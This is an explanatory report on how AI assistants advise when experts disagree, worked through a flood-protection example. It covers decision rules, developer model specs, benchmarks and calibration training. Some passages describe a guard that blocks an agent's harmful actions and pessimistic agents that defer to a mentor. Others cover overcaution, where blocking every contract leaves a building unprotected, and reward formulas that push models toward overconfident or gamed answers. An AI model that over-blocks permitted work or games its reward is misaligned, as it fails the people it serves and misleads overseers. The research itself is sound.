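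Choosing the wrong option near a switch point does little harm. Choosing the neighbouring option instead of the best one lowers the owner's utility by 5 points for every 10 percentage points between the true probability and the switch point. A survey to find out whether the chance is 38% or 42% would therefore rarely be worth paying for.

Switch points also depend on the owner's utilities. If disruption lowered the value of raising the floor from 90 to 85 when there is no flood, raising it would be the best option only when the chance of a flood is between 27% and 33%. At a value of 80, it would never be the best. Asking the owner again how disruptive the building work would be could therefore help more than a better flood forecast. When several quantities are uncertain, the assistant may have to report only the one most likely to change the decision.

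The assistant considers pooling only after this. It can pool if it can defend the weights, for example with the experts' past forecasts, or if it knows how their evidence is related. Otherwise, it can check whether different weights would change the best option. Here raising the floor is best unless one expert deserves more than three times as much weight as the other, and the assistant can report that without claiming that 30% is correct. If the owner still wants a number, the assistant can give 30% and explain that it comes from weighting both experts equally. This check covers only averages, but if the experts have independent evidence and the district's base rate is 5%, the pooled probability is 68% and the wall is best.

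Finally, the assistant gives the reason for any recommendation in words the owner can agree or disagree with:

| What the owner wants | Rule | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The best result on average, trusting both experts equally | Linear pool | Raise the ground floor |
| Never to be far from the best choice, whichever expert is right | Minimax regret | Raise the ground floor |
| The best result if the less favourable forecast is right | Maximin expected utility | Build a wall |
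| The best chance of an expected utility of at least 85 | Satisficing with a high threshold | Do nothing |

### A model reply

The assistant's reply might be:

> I'd raise the ground floor. One expert puts the chance of water above the ground floor in the next ten years at 10%, and another puts it at 50%. I couldn't find out why they differ, so I don't have a single figure I'd rely on. Given your costs and priorities, doing nothing is best if the chance is below about 20%, raising the floor is best between about 20% and 40%, and a wall is best above that. I suggest raising the floor because it's close to the best choice whichever expert is right. If you'd rather be protected in case the higher figure is right, I'd build the wall. I've ruled out the pump system because the wall does better on both figures. Before you sign anything, I'd ask what each expert looked at, because if they found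 separate signs of trouble, the risk could be higher than either of them thinks.

The reply shows the owner which rule the assistant used and what would change the advice, without using the words "utility" or "regret".

The reply is only as good as the list of options and uncertainties behind it. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can help people draw up such a list when planning under deep uncertainty. In their four-step workflow, the language model picks out the parts of the problem from people's everyday descriptions, looks for perspectives they may have missed, combines everything into one model of the problem and writes that as a computer program. People check and correct the output at each step.

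Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems, controlling pollution in a lake and bidding in an electricity market as a wind-power producer. The results were acceptable after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a standard benchmark with a public solution, so the model may have seen it in training, but they chose the electricity problem partly to go against what the model had likely learned. They recommend using language models to help planners, not to plan on their own, because the models' reasoning over many steps is unreliable. Newer models may be more reliable, but human checking would still be useful. In the flood example, the owner would notice sooner than the assistant that a wall would block the only door.

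### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about their uncertainty and to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that they can take a side when asked but should not say what they think people want to hear. An assistant that noticed the owner's reluctance to spend money should therefore not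 give A's 10% more prominence.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage on paternalism from the new Spec. OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences and to help people reflect. But the model should not treat its prediction of what a person would eventually decide as a decision the person has already made.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Anthropic wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific bodies. Claude should offer balanced information on questions that are really contested, but should avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis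 on character with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, but the two approaches lead to much the same advice for the owner in the flood example.

These principles don't settle which decision rule to use, because an assistant can be truthful about its uncertainty by saying either "about 30%, but I'm not sure" or "between 10% and 50%". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

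### A crank among the experts

One objection to the procedure is that it gives bad experts too much influence. Suppose the assistant also finds C, who puts the chance of a flood at 95% because of a theory about the phases of the moon. If the assistant includes C, its range runs from 10% to 95%. The pump is no longer dominated, and the minimax-regret advice changes from raising the floor to building the wall, because the floor's largest regret is now 31 points and the wall's is 20.

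Pooling is less sensitive to C. If A and B share the rest of the weight equally, the wall ranks above the raised floor only when C gets more than 15% of the weight. The assistant can ask whether C's record or evidence supports that much weight. The moon theory doesn't, so C should also be left out of the range.

An unpopular view can still be well supported. If C were a drainage engineer who had found a collapsed pipe under the street, the 95% would belong in the range even if no other expert agreed. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant to give each perspective attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Those two standards conflict in the engineer's case, and the evidence should count for more.

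In that version, OpenAI also warned against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view, and listed selective omission of viewpoints as a way of steering users. The assistant can respect both warnings by mentioning C's estimate in one sentence and explaining why it ignored that estimate. An owner who has already heard about C then knows that the assistant didn't overlook the estimate.

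### How much disagreement to show

The model reply contains four percentages and four options, which may be too much for some owners. The problem is worse for people who ask several AI systems the same question. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often such people should expect to see disagreement. In their mathematical model, independent advisers answer a yes/no question, each with the same better-than-chance probability of being right. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side.

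As the panel grows, the majority becomes more reliable, but a split also becomes almost certain. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split 61% of the time. A large enough panel will be split more often than its majority is right, but only if the advisers are each right less than 80% of the time. This first happens with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, or with 6 who are each right 60% of the time.

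A split therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, but the size of the majority still matters. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when the vote is 8–6. In this model only the margin counts, so an 8–6 vote is exactly as strong as a 2–0 vote. Real AI systems often share training data and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than the model implies.

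This research involved no human participants, though Sasahara and colleagues cite some studies that did. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found in *More isn't always better* that one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to go along with the rest, while wider disagreement confused them. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found in *Does more advice help?* that second opinions helped people rely on an AI system appropriately only if they didn't see too many disagreements with the system's correct answers.

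Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three ways of presenting a panel's answers. A system could show each adviser's verdict, show the verdicts together with the margin and an estimated confidence, or give one reconciled answer with a confidence and let users open the full panel. They don't claim to know which is best. They would have every version explain how much disagreement is normal and keep a minority's warning of a serious risk visible, even in a reconciled answer.

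The model reply is closest to the reconciled answer, because it gives the recommendation first and then the reasons. An assistant could shorten it to the first paragraph and offer the rest on request. If nine experts agreed with A and only B said 50%, the assistant should still mention B, since a flood is a serious risk and leaving B out would save only one sentence.

### Caution the owner did not ask for

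A third objection is that robust rules impose caution that people may not want and didn't ask for. If the assistant recommends the wall and A is right, the owner ends up 20 points worse off than if they had done nothing. Minimax regret is less cautious, but the raised floor it recommends still scores five points below the best option on each expert's figures. Pooling with equal weights also makes a choice for the owner, about how much to trust each expert.

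No default is neutral, so the assistant should use one that most owners would accept once they understood it, and make it easy to reject. Raising the floor meets that test fairly well because averaging and minimising regret both support it. The assistant should recommend the wall only if the owner wants more caution or the stakes justify taking a wider range of beliefs seriously.

The choice of default matters more for an AI developer than for a single human adviser. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Similarly, a company that trained its models to use maximin expected utility for everyone would set the level of caution for millions of people who have never heard of the rule.

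If an owner says they are happy to take the risk, the assistant should therefore warn them once, clearly, that doing nothing is the worst of the four options if B is right, and then help with what they have chosen. But the owner's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify exposing other people to it, such as tenants who sleep on the ground floor.

### Agents that guard against the worst plausible hypothesis

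An agent with delegated authority can often return the most important choices to the owner. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's guidance that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. Similarly, the agent in the flood example could collect quotes and book a survey without asking, but check with the owner before signing a contract. Anthropic's constitution also recommends pausing for human confirmation just before a potentially destructive action.

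The agent can't always ask, and some researchers have proposed an agent that guards against the worst hypothesis that the agent still finds plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter define an agent that considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it gains experience. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward over those models is highest. This is maximin expected utility with a set of beliefs determined by the evidence.

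In the earlier example, nineteen of twenty experts put the chance of a flood at 10% and one puts it at 90%. If the experts have equal weight, the 10% hypothesis has a probability of 95%. With a level of 90%, the agent keeps only that hypothesis and does nothing. With a level of 97%, it keeps both hypotheses and builds the wall. If a neighbour's building then floods, the dissenter's weight rises to 32%, and the agent builds the wall at either level.

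An agent this cautious might never learn anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of handing over control falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

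The proofs assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. The agent is also idealised and would need far more computing power than any real agent has. Its caution has a drawback too, because unprecedented events can be good as well as bad. For example, an owner's agent might refuse to try a new and better flood barrier until the mentor had used it.

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate guard that checks an agent's actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. Since nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true, the guard looks for one that is both plausible and alarming. In one version, it finds the hypothesis with the highest value of

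probability of the hypothesis given the data × probability of harm under that hypothesis,

and uses the probability of harm under that hypothesis as its cautious estimate.

Suppose the agent wants to open a sluice gate to drain the owner's yard. One hypothesis, with a probability of 95%, implies a 0.1% chance of flooding the neighbour. The other, with a probability of 5%, implies a 90% chance. The guard multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its chance of flooding, which gives 0.00095 and 0.045. It uses the 90% figure because that hypothesis has the larger product, and so blocks the action. A guard that averaged the two hypotheses would estimate the risk at 4.6% and might allow the action.

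Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. When the observations are not independent, they derive a different bound that holds with high probability. Both results require the true hypothesis to be among those considered, and someone has to define harm in advance. They leave open how to calculate the probabilities for a realistic system and how to keep the guard from blocking too many harmless actions.

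Blocking an action protects people only if doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing may be safe for the sluice gate, but it is the worst of the owner's four options if B is right. A guard that blocked every building contract because something might go wrong would leave the building unprotected. The owner's agent therefore has to treat doing nothing as an option with its own risks and compare it with the others in the same way.

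## How current models handle conflicting sources, and how to test them

To follow the procedure for the owner in the flood example, an assistant has to notice when sources rely on the same evidence, report disagreement fairly, and choose sensibly when the odds are unclear. Researchers have tested current models on each of these abilities, mostly in separate studies.

### Counting the same source twice

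Suppose the assistant finds six web pages about flooding near the building, three based on one survey and three on another. If it treats them as six independent reports, it will be too confident. A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether that helps.

Shao and colleagues built 2,976 small artificial worlds. In each, a yes/no statement has a known prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the worlds differ in how much a source's reports share errors. Each source has a view of the statement, which may be wrong, and each of its reports has some chance of reversing that view. If the source is always right and only the reports go wrong, the three reports are independent. If the source can be wrong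 but its reports never reverse its view, the three reports are identical. Two intermediate settings have correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

The prompt includes all of these numbers, so each world has one correct probability. The table shows that probability when the prior is 50% and all six reports are "yes". Each independent "yes" report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

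| Correlation between a source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Correct probability | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 78% | 78% |

Counting each source once is exactly right for copies. In every other case it throws away evidence.

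Shao and colleagues measured a model's error as the squared distance between its answer and the correct probability, then compared its answers with and without the instruction. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, which made their answers worse whenever the reports were not exact copies. With independent reports, their error rose from almost zero to 0.044. If they had used those answers to decide between yes and no, they would have been wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

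Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, treating three copies as if they were worth 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction cut its error on copies from 0.031 to 0.001, but raised its error on independent reports from 0.014 to 0.043. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault and often repeated the prior. The instruction reduced its error on independent reports from 0.079 to 0.065, though Luna hardly ever applied the rule correctly. The rule's answer differed from the prior in 415 worlds with independent reports, and Luna gave the rule's answer in one of them.

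Checking that a model obeys the instruction therefore doesn't tell a developer whether the instruction helps. Shao and colleagues suggest running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and comparing the Brier scores. They also tried a milder note, which said that copies add nothing, that the value of other reports depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid overcounting and undercounting. The note never raised a model's error by more than 0.0002 in the four models tested, so it is the safer choice for a developer who has not tested the model. The count-once instruction did better than the note in three of the sixteen combinations of model and correlation.

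Opus and Sol ran with some reasoning switched on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off, so the difference between the two pairs may come from that setting as much as from the models. All four also had exact error rates, which an adviser rarely gets. In a follow-up on 998 of the worlds, the researchers withheld those rates and described the dependence in words. Opus and Sol then matched the full-information answer in 319 and 435 worlds, down from all 998. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had enough information to calculate the answer.

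The way a source is labelled also affects how much weight models give its report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adjust at least partly for shared sources, but that they also weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. They also adopt a source's mistake more readily when it matches an answer they already find plausible. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared answers attributed to friends, human experts and other language models, and found that answers attributed to human experts influenced models more than those attributed to other models. An assistant might therefore move towards B's 50% only because a web page calls B a leading hydrologist.

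### Reporting that sources disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how often a response asserts something that its own sources dispute. A language model splits the response into single claims and checks each one against every source. The main score is

number of claims that some sources support and others contradict ÷ number of claims in the response.

A second score shows how one-sided the dispute is. For each claim it takes

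contradicting sources ÷ (supporting sources + contradicting sources),

and averages the result over all claims. Lower is better on both. If the owner's assistant wrote "The building has a 10% chance of flooding", A's report would support the claim and B's would contradict it, so the claim would count against the response. "Estimates range from 10% to 50%" would not count, because a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

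The checking step is fairly reliable. On 93% of 2,293 test items, it correctly detected whether the sources conflicted. Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions and asked for three-paragraph reports. The table shows the main score under three prompts.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
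| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Sources disputed about half the claims, and asking for balance made little difference. This doesn't mean that half of each report was misleading. The detailed rules required the models to attribute information to its source, and Liu and colleagues point out that a balanced passage such as "A reports X; B reports Y" can be split into two claims that each count as one-sided. The score also treats all sources alike, so a sound statement would count as disputed if it contradicted one of the owner's sources that predicted floods from the phases of the moon. All three models are small, so the scores may not apply to the strongest current ones.

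Specific feedback worked better than a general request. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims were in dispute and asked them to answer again. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a general instruction to weigh the evidence. On questions where the sources conflicted, the model corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. One model, asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, abandoned the right answer (only importing and selling it are illegal) because several official-looking pages contradicted it. An adviser who counts experts can make the same mistake.

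*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark from Google, is based on the idea that the right response depends on why the sources differ. It contains 458 search queries with about nine results each. Human annotators sorted the queries into five types, and the researchers defined the expected behaviour for each type. The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking mode on, behaved as expected.

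| How the sources relate | Queries | Expected response | Without a hint | When told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answer plainly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| They give different answers that can all be true | 115 | Combine them | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Present the debate neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Prefer the recent ones | 74.2% (with the row below) | 80.3% (with the row below) |
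| Some are wrong | 5 | Ignore them | | |

When opinions conflicted, the model often gave only one side or heavily favored it. When the sources agreed, it often expressed unjustified doubt. It could write a balanced answer when the need for one was clear. Just asking it to classify the conflict first raised its success on conflicting opinions to 73.3%.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) used the same benchmark and found that classifying conflicts is still difficult. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right type of conflict for 70.0% of the queries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 61.3%. Eleven cheaper models, built to choose between fixed options rather than write text, got between 50% and 67% right.

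The new study also casts doubt on the 36.2%. When Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the queries again without a hint, their judge accepted 82.4% of its answers on conflicting opinions. Thinking was off this time, but that probably explains little of the gap, since thinking had made only a small difference overall in the original study. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but with different prompts, and the newer judge was more lenient. When Khatri and colleagues switched to another judge, telling the model a predicted conflict type no longer helped, although telling it the correct type still did. These figures are therefore better for comparing prompts under one judge than for estimating how often a model presents both sides.

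Khatri and colleagues also tested how stable the classifications were. Shuffling the search results changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's classification for 9.4% of the queries, compared with 3.4% when they repeated the same prompt. In 96 queries where the sources agreed, they rewrote one source to give a false answer. The model recognised this as misinformation 52% of the time and wrongly flagged misinformation in 3% of the unaltered versions.

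A's and B's forecasts are conflicting research findings, so an assistant would meet the benchmark's standard by summarising both fairly, even if it did not tell the owner what to do.

### Choosing under known and unknown odds

Tests of models' choices between gambles more closely resemble the owner's decision, and they show that models differ in how much risk they accept. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), Grok 4.20 chose a gamble with a low chance of winning but a higher expected value, while Claude Opus 5 chose a certain payment because "expected value isn't the whole story for a one-shot decision." Most Anthropic models were fairly cautious with lotteries but fairly tolerant of risk in a questionnaire about activities such as adventure sports. Two assistants could therefore advise the owner with different degrees of caution, even though the owner had told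 neither how cautious to be.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models obeyed the axioms of expected utility more consistently when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched from a certain payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But it strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. It was also easy to influence, and never gambled after a prompt that described mild fear.

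The preference for known odds resembles the one in Ellsberg's urns, but a model that treats the unknown mix as 50% gives up nothing by choosing the known bet. To measure how strong the preference is, a tester would have to lower the known odds until the model switched. If it still chose the known bet at 40%, it would be accepting a lower chance of winning, by its own estimate, to avoid ambiguity.

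Size and training also seem to matter. Bini, Cong and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier on classic psychology questions in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers about probabilities but more human-like, less consistent answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while Claude 3 Opus made the typical human choice on four of six questions about preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains part of this. Telling a model to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility helped only modestly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning and conversational models form two groups in risky choices, and that explanations sway the conversational models more easily.

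These experiments mostly state the odds as numbers, whereas an inspector's report may say only that a flood is "unlikely". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability each model attached to 14 such expressions by having it choose between bets described in words and bets with stated odds. When they then replaced the numbers in a set of lotteries with expressions the models had treated as close to the same odds, the models' choices became less consistent. In an earlier survey that Wang and colleagues used, people read "unlikely" as about 25% and "very unlikely" as about 10%. Raising the floor becomes worthwhile for the owner at 20%, which lies between those two figures.

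Measuring whether a model maximises expected utility is also different from measuring whether it gives good advice. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimates how closely choices follow expected utility with the formula

chance of choosing an option = c × e^(α × expected utility of the option),

where c makes the chances sum to one. If α is 0, the choices are random, and as α grows, the agent chooses the best option more and more reliably. But a model that always built the owner's wall because it used maximin expected utility could get a low α, as if it were careless. Helzner says the method could be adapted to maximin with some technical work. It can't be adapted to rules like Levi's, which leave some options unranked, and the same would be true of belief dominance.

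### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests, most clearly the forecasting benchmarks, score what a model says about the facts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored models' probabilities for 1,367 real events by Brier score, calibration and the profit from betting against the market, and found that many models were already well calibrated. But these measures don't assess advice, so a model that gave the owner a well-calibrated 30% would score the same whether or not it recommended installing the pump. Gambling tests do score choices, but they usually supply one set of odds or none, rather than two experts' conflicting figures.

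No published benchmark seems to compare pooling with robust choice as ways for a model to give advice. The closest work is *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026), in which a language model turns a description of a situation into a set of uncertain quantities and ordinary optimisation software then finds a plan. In tests where the assumed structure of the problem was wrong, a robust plan had over 90% less regret, both on average and in the worst cases, than a plan based on single best estimates. This is a good reason to let software do the optimising. But it is weak evidence about how a model would advise someone whose experts disagree, because the software chose the plans and Mishra introduced the errors deliberately, which favours robust plans.

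### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal, and nobody has run it. Each item would describe a decision with several options and what each is worth to the owner, followed by reports from two or more experts. The background would determine how to treat the disagreement, but would never name a pooling rule. With the flood example, four items could look like this:

| Purpose of the item | Background | Correct treatment | Correct advice |
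|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying odds is right | A used gauge records and B inspected the drains, and both started from a district rate of 5% | Multiply the odds, which gives 68% | Build a wall |
| Averaging is right | A assumes that the council will clear the drains and B that it won't, and both are equally likely | Average, which gives 30% | Raise the ground floor |
| No weights can be defended | Two published reports give 10% and 50%, with no reasons and no track records | Compare the options on both figures | Any option except the pump, with a reason that fits |
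| The disagreement does not matter | B says 15% instead of 50% | Note that one option is best on both figures | Do nothing |

A model that always averaged, or always minimised the largest regret, would wrongly raise the floor in the first item, and one that always used maximin expected utility would wrongly build a wall in the second. To separate averaging from minimax regret, some items would need an uneven split, such as one expert against nineteen well-informed experts with independent evidence. The switch points should also be well away from 50%, because the common pooling rules often give results on the same side of that figure. Items with three or more sources would have to state which assumptions each source relies on. Tammet and colleagues show that when three or more arguments share uncertain premises, figures for each pair are not enough to calculate the combined probability.

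The first measure would be the **rate of dominated choices**, the share of replies that recommend a belief-dominated option. It should apply only to the last two items in the table, because a dominated option can be the right one when the experts have independent evidence.

The second would be the **largest regret** of the recommended option. Where the background fixes a single probability, this is the shortfall at that probability. In the multiplication item, for example, raising the floor has a regret of 14. Where no weights can be defended, the tester would take the largest shortfall over the experts' range. Scoring this way favours minimax regret, so it should not decide the ranking alone. In some versions, the owner should say how cautious they want to be. If they want protection in case the higher figure is right, building the wall is the correct advice, even though its largest regret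 is higher than the floor's.

Testers should also avoid comparing a model that lacks the base rate with one that has it. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) proves that a robust decision-maker can never guarantee a reward higher than the expected reward of someone who knows the prior. In one of its examples, the decision-maker who knows the prior does about 1.4% better.

The third measure would be the **switch-point error**, the distance in percentage points between the probability at which a model changes its recommendation and the probability at which it should. To find it, the tester would have both experts give the same probability and raise it in small steps. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) checks whether wording matters by describing one decision as a probability threshold, as a comparison of how bad two mistakes are, and as a bet. Acting above 33%,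 for instance, is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the owner, the 20% switch point means that failing to raise the floor before a flood costs four times as much as raising it needlessly. A model that changed its advice at 20% under one description and 35% under another would be responding to the wording.

The tester should ask for the probability and the recommendation separately, because the same choice can come from different combinations of beliefs and values, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains. An assistant that recommends the pump may think a flood is almost certain, or may put too much value on staying dry. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly checks whether a model accepts a contract exactly when its stated chance of success is above some threshold.

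The last measure would be **stability when an expert is duplicated**. The tester would add a web page that repeats B's report word for word. In the multiplication item, a model that counted the copy as new evidence would raise the flood probability from 68% to 98% and switch from the wall to the pump. With an averaging model, one copy would raise the figure only from 30% to 37%, which still favours raising the floor, and it would take three copies to push the average past 40%. The test should therefore record the stated probability as well as the advice. Some items should add a new report from B's firm that does contain further evidence, so that a model can't score well by ignoring every page after the first.

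Two easy variations would test what else affects the advice. The first changes the order of the reports. The second changes how a source is labeled, as *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) does by attributing the same opposing answer to an anonymous assistant, to one with no special expertise, or to a specialist. A small shift toward the specialist's answer is not a mistake, since a specialist may deserve somewhat more weight. But the label should not change the advice when an item fully describes the experts' evidence.

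Each item should also come in several versions: one with exact numbers, one with words such as "unlikely", and one with full reports that the model must search for the relevant facts. Opus and Sol were nearly perfect when the prompt supplied every number, so the first version might not distinguish the best current models. If each model had to end its reply with the name of one option, a simple program could do most of the scoring, without a judge whose leniency could change the results. The test need not be expensive, since Shao and colleagues collected 57,600 responses from four commercial models for $99.45.

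### Two replies scored

Suppose two models receive the item in which no weights can be defended. The first replies:

> One expert puts the chance of a flood at 10% and the other at 50%. They're both qualified, and I can't tell which is right. I'd install the pump system because the risk could be high and it gives you the best protection if a flood comes.

The second replies:

> I'd raise the ground floor. It's the best option if the chance of a flood is between about 20% and 45%, and close to the best if the chance is 10% or 50%. I couldn't find out why the experts differ. If you need one number, 30% gives them equal weight.

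The tester then adds a copy of B's report and asks both models again. The first model gives the same answer. The second model still recommends raising the floor, but now gives 37% as its single number.

| Measure | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended option | Pump system | Raise the ground floor |
| Dominated choice | Yes | No |
| Largest regret | 37.5 | 5 |
| Average error in the stated switch points | None stated | 2.5 percentage points |
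| Change after the copy is added | None | Single number rises from 30% to 37% |

The first reply would probably pass the CONFLICTS standard because it presents both forecasts neutrally. It is also more stable than the second reply. But the wall is better than the pump on both figures.

The second reply gives much better advice but contains two mistakes. It puts the upper switch point at 45% instead of 40%, which could make the owner lose at most 2.5 points of utility. It also counts the copied report as a third expert, which doesn't change the advice here but would have if the average had started just below 40%.

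## Training an assistant to pool and to choose robustly

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many answers, a formula assigns each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Several research groups have trained models to give accurate probabilities. Training them to give good advice when experts disagree is harder, because someone first has to decide what counts as good advice.

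### Rewards for accurate probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose a model believes that the chance of a flood is 30%. If it states a probability q, its expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q².

If the model believes a flood has a 30% chance, its expected score is 0.21 if it states 30%, and 0.25 if it states either 10% or 50%. Lower scores are better, so the model does best by stating the probability it believes. If the errors were not squared, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4q, where q is the stated probability, and this is lowest when q is zero. A model trained on that formula would learn to state 0% whenever it thought a flood less likely than not.

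Most training for reasoning uses a cruder reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and models become overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with its answer, and used the formula

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

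A model can't benefit from giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0%. This avoids any penalty, but the reward is exactly 0. An answer with a probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

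Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
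| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the task the model trained on, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting alone helped much less: asking the model in the middle row to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tests, the best model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. For the flood owner, that error is as wide as the range in which raising the floor is the best option. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons.

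*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already applied scoring rules to whole paragraphs. The model writes about a topic, and a reader uses the text to estimate the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. The logarithm is not a problem here, because the reader spreads probability over all the possible answers and the model can't gain by picking a wrong one. Llama 2 7B trained this way was much better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement extended to scientific questions and biographies, which it had not trained on. Llama 2 is an old model, but the method suits an adviser because it rewards the model for leaving its owner with accurate beliefs.

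### What a scoring rule leaves out

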